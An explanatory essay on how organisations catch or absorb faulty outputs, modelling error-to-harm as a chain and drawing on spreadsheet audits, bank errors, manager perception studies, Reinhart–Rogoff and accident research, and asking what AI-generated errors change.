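# How organisations absorb faulty information from people and machines, and whether they will absorb AI errors

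## How a faulty output becomes a bad decision

Companies, hospitals and government offices base decisions on information from employees and machines, and some of it is wrong. Someone types an extra digit into a sales report, or a program adds up the wrong column. A faulty output is any wrong figure, report, recommendation or action that a person or machine produces and passes on for use. Large organisations handle many faulty outputs, but most days pass without a disaster.

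Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces a good deal of what people in offices read and act on, and some of it is wrong. Some people expect organisations to cope with these errors as they have coped with errors from other sources. Others argue that AI removes the conditions that made coping possible. This disagreement is hard to judge in general terms because "coping" covers several different things. It is easier to judge by following a single error from where it starts to where it does harm.

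### From error to harm

A faulty output does harm only if it passes the checks, changes a decision, and goes uncorrected until its effects can't be undone. A warehouse employee might, for example, count 40 boxes of gloves but type 400. An AI tool that summarises contracts might give a supplier's notice period as 30 days when it is actually 90.

An output passes the checks when no person or automatic control stops it before someone uses it. Most checks are light. A supervisor who skims the stock list is making a plausibility check, which managers call a sniff test. The supervisor looks quickly at whether a result seems reasonable, without retracing how the employee got it. An entry of 400 boxes stands out if the warehouse has never held more than 60. But thirty days is an ordinary notice period, so if that figure is wrong, only someone who opens the contract will find the mistake.

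An error that gets through may still make no difference. If the buyer orders gloves on the first of every month whatever the count, the wrong count of 400 changes nothing. If the buyer orders only when stock falls below 100, it prevents an order the warehouse needed. The wrong notice period likewise matters only if the firm wants to leave the contract. A bad decision here means one that would have been different, and better, without the faulty output, so decisions that turn out badly for other reasons do not count.

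The last factor is whether the mistake can be reversed. Everyone can see when gloves are running low, and the mistake does little harm if the supplier delivers the next day, but more if delivery takes three weeks. The manager who trusted the summary and gives notice six weeks before the contract ends has already missed the deadline, so the firm pays for another term unless the supplier agrees to release it. Someone must also have the authority to act. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) points out that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody is allowed to pause the system or redirect the case.

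An organisation absorbs a faulty output when it prevents serious harm at any of these points by catching the output, giving it little weight, or reversing its effects in time.

### The chain as a product

Put as arithmetic, the chain is a multiplication:

*harmful decisions = outputs × share wrong × share that pass the checks × share that change a decision × share that nobody reverses in time*

Suppose an office produces 10,000 outputs in a year and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. The checks miss 30% of these, so 150 get through. Of those, 20% are decisive, which gives 30 bad decisions. The office fails to reverse half of them in time, leaving 15 harmful decisions from the 10,000 outputs.

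Suppose a tool raises the number of outputs to a million and cuts the share that are wrong to 1%, with everything else unchanged. The later steps are also weaker in the third column of the table, where the checks miss 60% of errors and 80% of the missed errors are decisive.

| | Original office | More outputs, fewer wrong | The same, with weaker later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
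| Wrong | 5%: 500 | 1%: 10,000 | 1%: 10,000 |
| Pass the checks | 30%: 150 | 30%: 3,000 | 60%: 6,000 |
| Change a decision | 20%: 30 | 20%: 600 | 80%: 4,800 |
| Nobody reverses in time | 50%: 15 | 50%: 300 | 50%: 2,400 |

The tool in the middle column is wrong less often than the people it joins, and it leads to one harmful decision for every 3,333 outputs, compared with one for every 667. The organisation still ends up with twenty times as many harmful decisions, because volume grew a hundredfold while the error rate fell only fivefold. To bring harmful decisions back down to 15 at that volume, the tool could be wrong no more than once in 2,000 outputs, or once in 16,000 with the weaker later steps.

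These numbers are all invented and show only how the arithmetic works. An error rate alone, whether low or high, does not determine whether errors lead to bad decisions. An office where half of all drafts contain mistakes is in no danger if someone reliably corrects the mistakes before anything depends on the drafts.

The product is also only a count of harmful decisions, so a mistake that costs fifty dollars adds as much to it as one that costs nine hundred million. Two organisations with 15 harmful decisions each may therefore be in very different positions. The count also doesn't show whether the 15 came one at a time or all on the same morning, as they might if many offices relied on the same faulty model.

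Each share has to be measured on the errors that actually reached that step, because earlier checks can change the mix of errors. Suppose that of the 500 faulty outputs in the first column, 100 are gross errors that would change any decision they touched and 400 are slight ones that would change none, so 20% are decisive overall. If the checkers in one office catch every gross error and 250 of the slight ones, the 150 errors that get through are all slight and lead to no bad decisions. If the checkers in another office catch 350 slight errors and no gross ones, roughly as a proofreader would who corrects spelling but never asks whether the premise is true, 150 errors again get through, and 100 of them lead to bad decisions. The checks miss 30% of errors in both offices, and multiplying by the overall 20% would wrongly give 30 bad decisions for each.

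Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% only if the second is as likely to catch the errors the first missed as any others. Often the second reviewer checks the same screen in the same way and misses the same errors.

### Absorbed errors, near misses and luck

In April 2024 Citigroup, the American bank, meant to credit $280 to a customer's account but credited $81 trillion. Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. The bank reversed the entry several hours later. The successful check differed from the failed one because it started from the balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook.

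Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports the bank's position that a payment of this size could never have gone out and that further controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is plausible, and it would mean that the bank was never very close to a loss. But in 2020 the same bank wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it had meant to make an interest payment of $7.8 million, and a two-year legal battle followed. The $81 trillion error was far larger but cost less because it sat in the bank's own ledgers, where the bank could cancel it without asking anyone.

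Banks call the $81 trillion entry a near miss. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and thirteen the year before, according to an internal report that Lake describes. These counts could be a good sign, because the bank caught the errors, or a bad one, because it made so many. They are hard to interpret partly because definitions of "near miss" differ. The AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, applies the term to an error that did the patient no harm "either through early detection or sheer luck". *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), uses it more narrowly, for an event that never reached the patient. Under the IHI definition, a nurse who discovers a dispensing error before giving the drug has had a near miss. If the nurse hands over the wrong drug and the patient recognises it and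 refuses, that is a no-harm incident. In *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) asked health workers, regulators and people from other high-risk industries what the term means and found no clear agreement.

The broad meaning of "near miss" is more useful for following errors through an organisation. It covers any error that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or happened to do none. The term should be used with some caution because it groups errors that a check stopped, which are evidence that the check works, with errors that were harmless by luck, for example because the customer happened to be on holiday. Errors of the second kind are evidence of very little, and the same error could cause harm next time.

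Organisations absorb some of the errors that nobody notices, as when a manager gives a wrong figure little weight and decides correctly on other grounds. Other unnoticed errors do harm that nobody traces back to them. A bank that turns down a sound borrower because of a wrong credit record will probably never learn that it lost a good customer, and the borrower may never learn the reason for the refusal. An organisation that estimates its harmful decisions from complaints and incident reports misses this kind of harm. It could find some of it by checking a sample of finished work for mistakes, as researchers have done with business spreadsheets, and then working out what each mistake changed.

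### Advisory and binding outputs

In the middle of the chain, whether an error changes a decision depends heavily on what people do with the output. People weigh an advisory output with other information before deciding. A binding output takes effect by itself, or staff treat it as settled fact. The same credit score is advisory when a loan officer reads it beside the applicant's accounts and binding when software refuses any loan below a certain score. It is also binding when the loan officer has the accounts but never opens them, so job descriptions are a poor guide to whether an output is advisory or binding.

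An error can do harm even when the output is only advice. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays with diagnostic advice beside them. The physicians could see the images and were free to disagree, but they were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. This is some reason to use the same chain from faulty output to bad decision for both kinds of source.

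A trading error on 2 May 2022 involved both kinds of output within a few minutes. A trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares but, through a typing error, created an order for $444 billion. The system produced 711 warning messages. Global Relay's *Citi incurs £61.6m in fines for lack of effective trading controls* explains that the system put them into a single alert with only the first 18 lines visible. Two of the warnings were "hard blocks", which the trader could not override, and they stopped $248 billion. The rest were "soft blocks", which were in effect advice. The trader overrode them and pressed OK on a final pop-up that displayed a value of $196 billion.

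Further controls removed another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells large orders in portions over the day. From then on the order was binding, in the sense that sales would continue unless someone intervened. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices dropped for a few minutes. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, partly because it had no hard block to reject the whole order.

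So the checks let through about 43% of the order by value, and more than 99% of that was cancelled in time. The FCA found that the firm's own monitoring was too slow to escalate the alerts, so the slow pace of the selling was mostly what prevented a much larger loss. The warnings that worked were the binding ones. Although a binding output is dangerous when it is wrong and pushes an action forward, one that stops an action is often the best protection available.

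### Where AI enters the chain

By the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US employees used AI in their jobs, most often for writing, research and problem-solving (Gallup polling reported in Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Organisations are also adopting agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were using agents beyond the pilot stage. However, in a November 2026 study of large US companies by the research firm PYMNTS, only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently.

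Most of this use still looks advisory. Among US firms that use AI, 66% use it only to augment tasks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. That category can cover both a draft that an employee rewrites and one that an employee forwards unread. How people work with the tools may be more informative. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or an article in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its tool for longer tasks that the model carries out with less supervision, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. A person who goes through 13 rounds has a dozen chances to notice an error before the draft is finished, while a person who gives one prompt has to do nearly all the checking at the end and may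 not do it.

AI will almost certainly raise the number of outputs, and for many tasks it may lower the share that is wrong. The number of harmful decisions also depends on the other shares in the chain. Those come from experience with human colleagues and older software, so the question is which of them change when the error comes from AI.

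## Evidence that most faulty information does little damage

Much of what researchers know about how organisations cope with faulty information comes from spreadsheets. Almost every business uses them, few of the people who build them are trained in programming, and researchers can open them and look for mistakes. A much-quoted review by Raymond Panko reported errors in 94% of working spreadsheets and 5.2% of formulas. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, doubted the second figure because 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it came from a study that had counted auditors' queries about early drafts. They audited 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.9% to 1.8% of formulas, which they thought was almost certainly too low. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 2,000 formulas would contain 20 faulty ones on average. Most businesses that rely on such spreadsheets get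 by, so either the errors do little damage or someone deals with them.

### What happened when auditors corrected the errors

The same three researchers did a second audit to measure the effects of errors, and published it before the first as *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007). Twenty-five volunteers from five organisations (two consulting companies, a large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college) each supplied a working spreadsheet. Two researchers checked each spreadsheet separately, combined their findings and discussed every suspicious item with the person who built the spreadsheet. They corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important figure that depended on it.

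The researchers raised 381 issues. After talking to the builders, they confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the 25 spreadsheets, and 66 of these errors were in just two spreadsheets. Correcting 47 of the 117 errors had no effect.

| Change in the figure after correction | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| 10% to 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| No percentage, because the figure started at zero | 4 |

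About 80% of the errors changed the figure by less than 10% or not at all. The exceptions could be very large, up to $110.5 million in one spreadsheet and $74 million in another. How much an error matters depends partly on the size of the total it belongs to. One spreadsheet contained an error of $13.9 million, yet no error in it changed a figure by more than 3.6%. In another, the largest error was only $272,000, but one figure changed by 142%.

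The paper contains a harmless error of its own. One sentence gives the number of confirmed errors as 177, although the sentence before it and the table of results both give 117. Croll (2008) copied the 177 into the text of *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, just above a table that gives 117. One of the consulting companies had handed over five error-free spreadsheets, and Croll wanted to know how likely an organisation was to do that by chance. The misprint did not affect his answer because he worked from the counts for each spreadsheet. However, he also gave 16 out of 20 as 75%, when it is 80%, and went on to assume that a quarter of spreadsheets are free of errors. He therefore put the chance at about 1 in 1,000, when the right percentage would have made it about 1 in 3,000. Chance is a poor explanation at either figure, so his conclusion stands.

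Many of the 47 errors without effect were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell held the same value as the right one. For example, a formula might pick up last year's tax rate in a year when the rate has not changed. Its result will be wrong the first time the rate changes, so an audit a year later could find fewer harmless errors in the same spreadsheet.

Other errors were in figures that no other figure depended on. The researchers had expected each spreadsheet to lead up to a few key results and were surprised to find hundreds or thousands of results that no further calculation used. Some of these were in parts of the spreadsheet that nobody used any more. A person could still read a wrong result and act on it, but the mistake could not spread to other figures.

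Powell and colleagues also suggest that builders notice and correct errors in the results they care about, which leaves mainly unimportant errors for an auditor to find. Consistent with this, some builders already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer, and others thought the result was close enough. But builders were not always more careful when more was at stake. A spreadsheet for scheduling doctors and nurses was nearly perfect, although a mistake in it would at worst have given someone awkward shifts. The spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and prone to error.

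Even when people use a wrong figure to make a decision, the decision may not change. Suppose a charity ranks ten projects by expected benefit and funds the best five. If an analyst overstates the benefit of the top project, the charity still funds the same five. If the analyst understates the benefit of the fifth project, the sixth may replace it, but if the fifth is worth 52 and the sixth is worth 50, the charity loses only 2. Pannell argues along these lines in *Garbage in, garbage out?* that poor input data is often a less serious problem for choosing projects than people think. Several errors in the figures for the same project may also cancel out. The argument is weaker when errors are large compared with the gaps between projects. If an analyst credits a worthless project with a benefit of 90, it replaces the fifth project and the charity loses the whole 52.

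The audit probably missed some of the worst errors. The researchers had no practical way to check most of the typed-in data, because nobody had documented its source. They also could not tell from a spreadsheet whether its builder had misunderstood the problem, which they thought might be the most harmful kind of mistake. The volunteers chose which spreadsheet to hand over, and few people would pick their worst. Finally, the audit traced each error only as far as a figure in a cell, and nobody recorded whether the $110.5 million error had changed anyone's decision.

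### What managers reported

For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in businesses, non-profit organisations and government about spreadsheet errors and their effect on decisions. All but one had come across errors in spreadsheets. The most common problem was inaccurate data, which 76% mentioned and which the audit largely left out. Almost half had inherited errors by reusing an old spreadsheet, and a third had seen mistakes in the assumptions or structure of a model.

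Of the 44 respondents whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences of errors in their organisation. Nine of the other 19 had little to fear because they did not base important decisions closely on spreadsheets. Of the 35 who did, 25 were strongly concerned. Most respondents could also name a loss or a bad decision that an error had caused, and some knew of managers who had lost their jobs over errors.

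No respondent suggested that bad decisions were anywhere near as common as faulty spreadsheets, which supports the idea that organisations absorb faulty information. Formal controls can't explain the difference, because hardly any of the organisations outside the financial sector had them. Only 13% of respondents ran test cases and 7% used auditing software. But 43 out of 45 checked whether the bottom line was plausible, and in 73% of cases somebody other than the builder also looked at the spreadsheet.

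Caulkins and colleagues drew three explanations from the interviews for why spreadsheet errors often do little damage. Large errors look wrong to experienced people, many spreadsheets aren't used for any specific decision, and people who use the rest also have other information. The second explanation is the least controversial. Some organisations used spreadsheets mainly to store data or draw charts, and a mistake in a chart that nobody uses to make a decision is unlikely to do much harm. The other two explanations are more important because they concern errors that could matter.

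### Whether large errors look wrong

A significant minority of respondents believed that plausibility checks catch exactly the errors that could do the most harm. An experienced manager notices when an analysis is badly wrong. A small error may go unnoticed, but it will rarely change a decision, and when it does, the options were close in value, so the organisation loses little by choosing the wrong one. If this is right, an organisation can miss many errors and still be fairly safe.

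The interviews also contain cases that do not fit this pattern. One analyst found a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which removed a significant part of the analysis. The result had already passed many plausibility checks, presumably because the total looked reasonable without the missing part. Plausibility checks detect strange results, so they can miss a large error if the result looks ordinary.

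Small errors can also add up when people repeat them. For several years, one large non-profit calculated returns on investment with a faulty worksheet. Each use may have seemed minor, but the mistake affected contracts worth about $10 million. Reuse gives people more chances to find a mistake, but it can also make them stop looking. Several analysts were extremely confident in their spreadsheets because they had used them many times.

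To notice that a figure is wildly off, a manager has to know roughly what it should be. *Opening Pandora's Box* (1996), by the management researchers William Starbuck and John Mezias, reviewed two studies from the 1970s that had asked managers how stable their markets were and compared the answers with financial reports and industry statistics. The managers' impressions had almost no relation to the measurements. The correlations ran from -0.29 to 0.07 in a study of 102 managers and from -0.24 to 0.21 in a study of 51 division heads.

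Stability is a vague idea, so Mezias and Starbuck asked executives for something simpler, the previous year's sales of their own business unit, and compared the answers with the actual figures. *How well do you know your company* (Vermeulen, 2008) reports that the average answer was 475.7% off. This average is a poor guide to the typical manager. A slide by Starbuck, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, gives the spread of errors among managers on executive MBA courses. About 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%, while another 35% guessed too low by 75% to 100%, and 24% guessed too high by 200% to 4,800%. An underestimate can't be more than 100% off, so an average error of several hundred per cent must come mostly from the minority who guessed far too high.

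More experienced managers were no more accurate, and Starbuck (2004), in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*, adds that accuracy was also unrelated to managers' job specialism. This is a problem for anyone who relies on plausibility checks. If a unit sold $10 million of goods but its manager believes it sold about $2 million, an erroneous report of $2.1 million will look right to the manager and the correct report will look wrong. Starbuck also points out that one person's errors tend to be consistent with each other, because people expect related things to agree. A manager who wrongly believes that the firm is stable will probably also believe that its market is calm, so asking the same manager a second question is a weak check on the first answer.

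These results probably make managers look worse than they are at work. Few people check a sales report against memory alone when they can look at last quarter's report. The wording of a question matters too. At one company that had made quality its top priority, Mezias and Starbuck asked managers for their department's "sigma", a statistical measure of its error rate. Vermeulen reports that seven in ten declined to give a figure and that the rest were off by 715.1% on average. When the researchers asked those who had answered what percentage of products had errors, almost seven in ten came within 50% of the right figure. Most of them had a usable idea of quality but could not express it in the company's official measure. When Mezias and Starbuck asked managers to place their organisations on a scale from "organic" to "mechanistic", one wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make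 it?" The researchers themselves warned that the errors in such studies may come from the research methods.

The most reassuring finding may be that some managers said they did not know, because someone who knows they lack a figure can look it up. A wrong belief also does no harm if it never affects a decision. The surveys did not track whether managers' beliefs affected their decisions, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Vermeulen thinks that managers mostly ignore the numbers and decide by experience and instinct, and that this is probably for the better. That would explain how firms survive their managers' mistakes about sales, but it would also mean that correct figures have little influence.

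Some evidence suggests that firms can tolerate a moderate amount of error in their executives' beliefs. Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, surveyed top executives about their company's market and compared the answers with later financial performance. Companies with moderately accurate executives did better than those whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. The survey can't establish that accuracy caused the difference, since better-run companies may differ in other ways. Still, the weaker results of the highly inaccurate group are a reason to doubt that organisations can absorb unlimited error. Mezias and Starbuck (2003), in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, recommended training managers, helping organisations to correct their mistakes, and designing organisations that can tolerate misperceptions, which implies that some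 organisations can't yet do so.

### Figures that inform people who know other things

The people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed described a looser link between spreadsheets and decisions than the researchers had first assumed. The researchers had started with a view they later called naïve, in which a leader compares the options' scores in a spreadsheet, adds some expert judgement and chooses, so an error in the spreadsheet leads almost automatically to an error in the decision. In the interviewees' accounts, a spreadsheet might show what a project would cost, for instance, but not whether it was worth it. One financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision", and another said it was his job to interpret the analysis in the light of other factors.

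Often there was no single moment of decision. A company that invests in a new line of business does so through many small acts of support over months or years, while its leaders read a stream of reports. If one report contains an error, it is hard to identify a choice that the error spoiled. The leaders' information would have been unclear and incomplete anyway, and Caulkins and colleagues suggest that the error just makes it less clear. They add that a flawed spreadsheet may still leave people better informed than no spreadsheet would.

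When several people take part in a decision, their mistakes may partly cancel. Starbuck and Mezias cite studies in which the average of many people's perceptions was quite accurate although almost every individual was wrong. Mistakes cancel only if some people guess too high and others too low. Committee members who have all read the same faulty report will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

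As experimental support, Caulkins and colleagues cite a partly accidental study by Willemain and colleagues (2003). Willemain's group was testing whether visual aids help people make a series of decisions, and discovered that bad numbers had tainted the experiment. The researchers studied what participants did with the faulty aid and, together with a review of earlier work, took the results as evidence of a "robust human ability to overcome flawed decision support". The accident is in some ways a fairer test than a planned one, because nobody had designed the error to be easy to spot. But it was a single laboratory task in which participants played a game. In Gaube's X-ray experiment, wrong advice made physicians less accurate even though they could see the images. Having other information seems to reduce the effect of an error but not remove it.

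Some of the spreadsheets described in the interviews triggered actions automatically. At one health insurer, a database changed the units in which it counted prescription pills, but the spreadsheet that relied on it kept using the old units. The insurer automatically paid reimbursements that were too high, and nobody was comparing the figures with other information. Caulkins and colleagues treat such cases as routine data processing, which is reasonable in a study of how managers decide. However, their explanation for why errors do little damage therefore covers only spreadsheets whose figures a person considers before anything is done with them.

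### Errors that nobody reports

The interviews are better evidence of how organisations absorb faulty information than of how often they succeed. Caulkins and colleagues found their respondents mainly through personal and institutional contacts, because people are more willing to admit bad decisions to someone a friend has introduced. They also chose people with no known history of spreadsheet trouble, because publicly reported spreadsheet disasters can show that disasters happen but not how rare they are. But 45 such people, most of whom worked in one region, can't represent organisations in general, and their answers depend on memory and candour.

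A larger problem is that interviews, like incident reports, leave out the errors that nobody noticed. If half of the serious errors passed an organisation's plausibility checks and their effects looked like bad luck, its managers would have much the same experience as managers whose checks caught everything. The respondents who trusted their checks may have been right, but there is no way to tell from the interviews.

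There is also some evidence that checks are weakest where they matter most. At least eight respondents described important spreadsheets that received less review than ordinary ones. Senior executives working alone did one-off analyses for major decisions and showed them to nobody. Confidential spreadsheets had few readers, and urgent decisions left no time for a proper review. Respondents raised this unprompted, so more might have described it if asked. Powell and colleagues formed a similar impression at the financial firm with the error-prone tax spreadsheets. An organisation may therefore absorb most of its errors and still be exposed to the few that could do serious damage.

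An audit at an insurance company suggests how much harm can go unnoticed. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes how the company tested its underwriters, the employees who decide what premium to charge for a policy. Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average. The executives had expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost.

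The audit did not establish the right premium for any case, but whatever it was in the example, at least one of the two underwriters missed it by $3,600 or more. Such mistakes do not cancel out across customers, because when a premium is too high the customer may go elsewhere, and when it is too low the company wins a contract that loses money. One senior executive estimated the cost to the company at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

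Nobody at the company had noticed, because each customer normally gets a quote from one underwriter and nobody sees what a colleague would have charged. Before the audit, executives would probably have told an interviewer that pricing errors were few and small. The company survived, and its rivals' underwriters may have disagreed just as much, in which case the errors would not have put it at a disadvantage. Whether it absorbed them depends on what counts as serious harm. No single premium threatened the company, but together the pricing errors cost it far more than most of the spreadsheet errors in the audit could have.

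### Whether an error changed a decision

The insurance company could measure its problem because it could give the same case to many people. Most decisions are made only once, and it can be hard to tell whether an error mattered even when everyone knows what the error was.

The best-known example began in January 2010, when the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War, while those with less debt had grown. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula for the average stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and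 Denmark. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated average growth in the highly indebted countries as 2.2% a year.

The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap between -0.1% and 2.2%. The rest came from data that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out for some countries and years, and from their weighting of countries, which gave one bad year in New Zealand the same weight as 19 years in Britain. They accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their other choices. They also pointed out, correctly, that growth was still lower in highly indebted countries after the corrections, but the difference was much smaller and the data could not show whether debt caused low growth or the reverse.

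Politicians had used the paper to argue for cutting public spending. George Osborne cited the 90% threshold in a speech in February 2010, three months before he became Britain's finance minister, and Paul Ryan cited the research in a 2013 budget plan for the US House of Representatives. Critics concluded that a spreadsheet error had helped cause years of austerity.

The faulty figure led to a bad decision, by the definition used here, only if someone would have decided better without it. The mistake in the formula is very unlikely to have done so on its own. If the formula had included all five countries, the paper would have reported growth of about 0.2% a year instead of -0.1%, and anyone alarmed by the original figure would have been alarmed by the corrected one too. All the disputed choices together are more likely to have changed a decision, because growth of 2.2% a year would not have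 been much of a warning. But Osborne had called for spending cuts in 2009, before the paper existed, and governments in southern Europe cut spending when investors became unwilling to lend to them. The paper may have made cuts easier to defend, or persuaded some undecided people, without being decisive for any government. Economists also still disagree about how much damage the cuts did, so even proof that the paper influenced governments would not settle whether their decisions were worse.

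The formula attracted far more public attention than the weighting, probably because anyone can understand a missing row and nobody could defend it. One of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had exploited a similarly easy-to-understand error in a political fight over a budget. The other side's subtotals did not quite add up to the total. The discrepancy was trivial, but the respondent used it to cast doubt on the rest of the opposing analysis and won the vote. An auditor who measured only how far the total moved would have classed the error as harmless, even though it helped to decide the vote.

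## What accident research says about the errors that get through

Interviews with managers miss errors that nobody noticed. Accident research has the opposite bias, because investigators arrive only after an error has done visible harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, points out that investigators who find two faults after an accident will blame those faults, although nobody has looked for them in plants that had no accident. Accident cases are therefore a poor guide to how often organisations absorb errors, but they can show how absorption fails. Most accident researchers agree that disasters tend to have small beginnings, but they disagree about whether a well-run organisation can reliably stop small errors from growing.

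### Normal accidents

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow counts four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure water supply, which made things worse. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong. Otherwise, the whole core might have melted.

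Perrow developed normal accident theory from this case and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory relies on two properties of systems. One is complex interaction, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault near the end of the process can cause trouble near the beginning. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle holds up the later stations and everybody can see why.

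The other property is tight coupling, in which one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is no time to intervene. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of the steps or find a substitute for whatever is missing. Perrow adds that loosely coupled systems often have such buffers by chance, while in tightly coupled ones somebody has to design them in advance. By this standard, most of the offices in the spreadsheet interviews were loosely coupled. An analyst could usually ask for another day or withdraw a report, although nobody had introduced these options as safety measures.

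One argument in accident research is that some accidents are unavoidable because designers can't foresee every way that small failures might combine. Every part of a system can fail, including its operators and procedures, so small failures are always occurring. Designers can study each part separately and add safeguards against the failures they foresee, but they can't study every combination. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by a Norwegian research institute, calls this the combinatorial problem. A system with 100 parts has 100 single failures to consider, but 161,700 combinations of three failures and more than 3.9 million combinations of four. Nearly all of these may be harmless, but in a complex system a few will get around the safeguards and confuse the operators, and sooner or later one of those few will occur. Operators have time to work out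 what is happening if the system is loosely coupled, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before they can.

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because their possibility is part of the system, and he accepts that they are rare. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may still be unlikely within a plant's lifetime, so the theory is less alarming than its name. The theory does not include a figure for the probability.

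Perrow's argument explains why better management might not help. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because a fast-moving problem needs an immediate and coordinated response. But if its parts also interact in complex ways, it needs decentralised control, because only the people closest to the equipment are likely to understand an unexpected problem. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both.

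Perrow classed nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Mining and manufacturing are linear, and accidents there usually come from the failure of a single component, which somebody could have prevented. An industry can also become less tightly coupled, as air traffic control did when new rules separated aircraft and assigned them to narrow routes. Perrow wanted other dangerous industries to become simpler and less tightly coupled, and he thought society should abandon those that could cause a catastrophe and couldn't change. According to SINTEF, these included large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons.

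Perrow himself says that many famous disasters do not fit the theory. He attributes the Chernobyl explosion, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India to large, avoidable mistakes. Bhopal also led him to think that catastrophes are hard to produce. The leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had operated for decades without anything comparable. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. They were near misses because of luck, as each lacked some other condition for a catastrophe, such as the right wind or a population nearby.

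Perrow found the start of the year 2000 more reassuring. Many computers could not handle the new date, and some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Organisations had also used years of warning to repair their systems, and people everywhere were watching for trouble.

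### Layers of defence

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each alarm, procedure or human check has holes, and an error usually causes harm only when the holes in many layers line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people doing the work, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, perhaps by leaving a ward short of staff or installing an alarm that nobody trusts.

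The model shows why several mediocre checks can be very effective together. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 1 error in 1,000 passes all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the second and third checks always miss the same errors, the third adds nothing, and 1 error in 100 gets through. The table applies these rates to an office that makes 500 errors a year.

| How the checks fail | Errors that pass all three | In a year with 500 errors |
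|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| The third misses half of what passes the first two | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| The second and third always fail together | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| All three always fail together | 1 in 10 | 50 |

In every row, each check on its own misses 10% of errors, so an organisation that tests its checks one at a time can't tell which row describes it. To find out, it would have to send known errors through the whole sequence and count how many get through.

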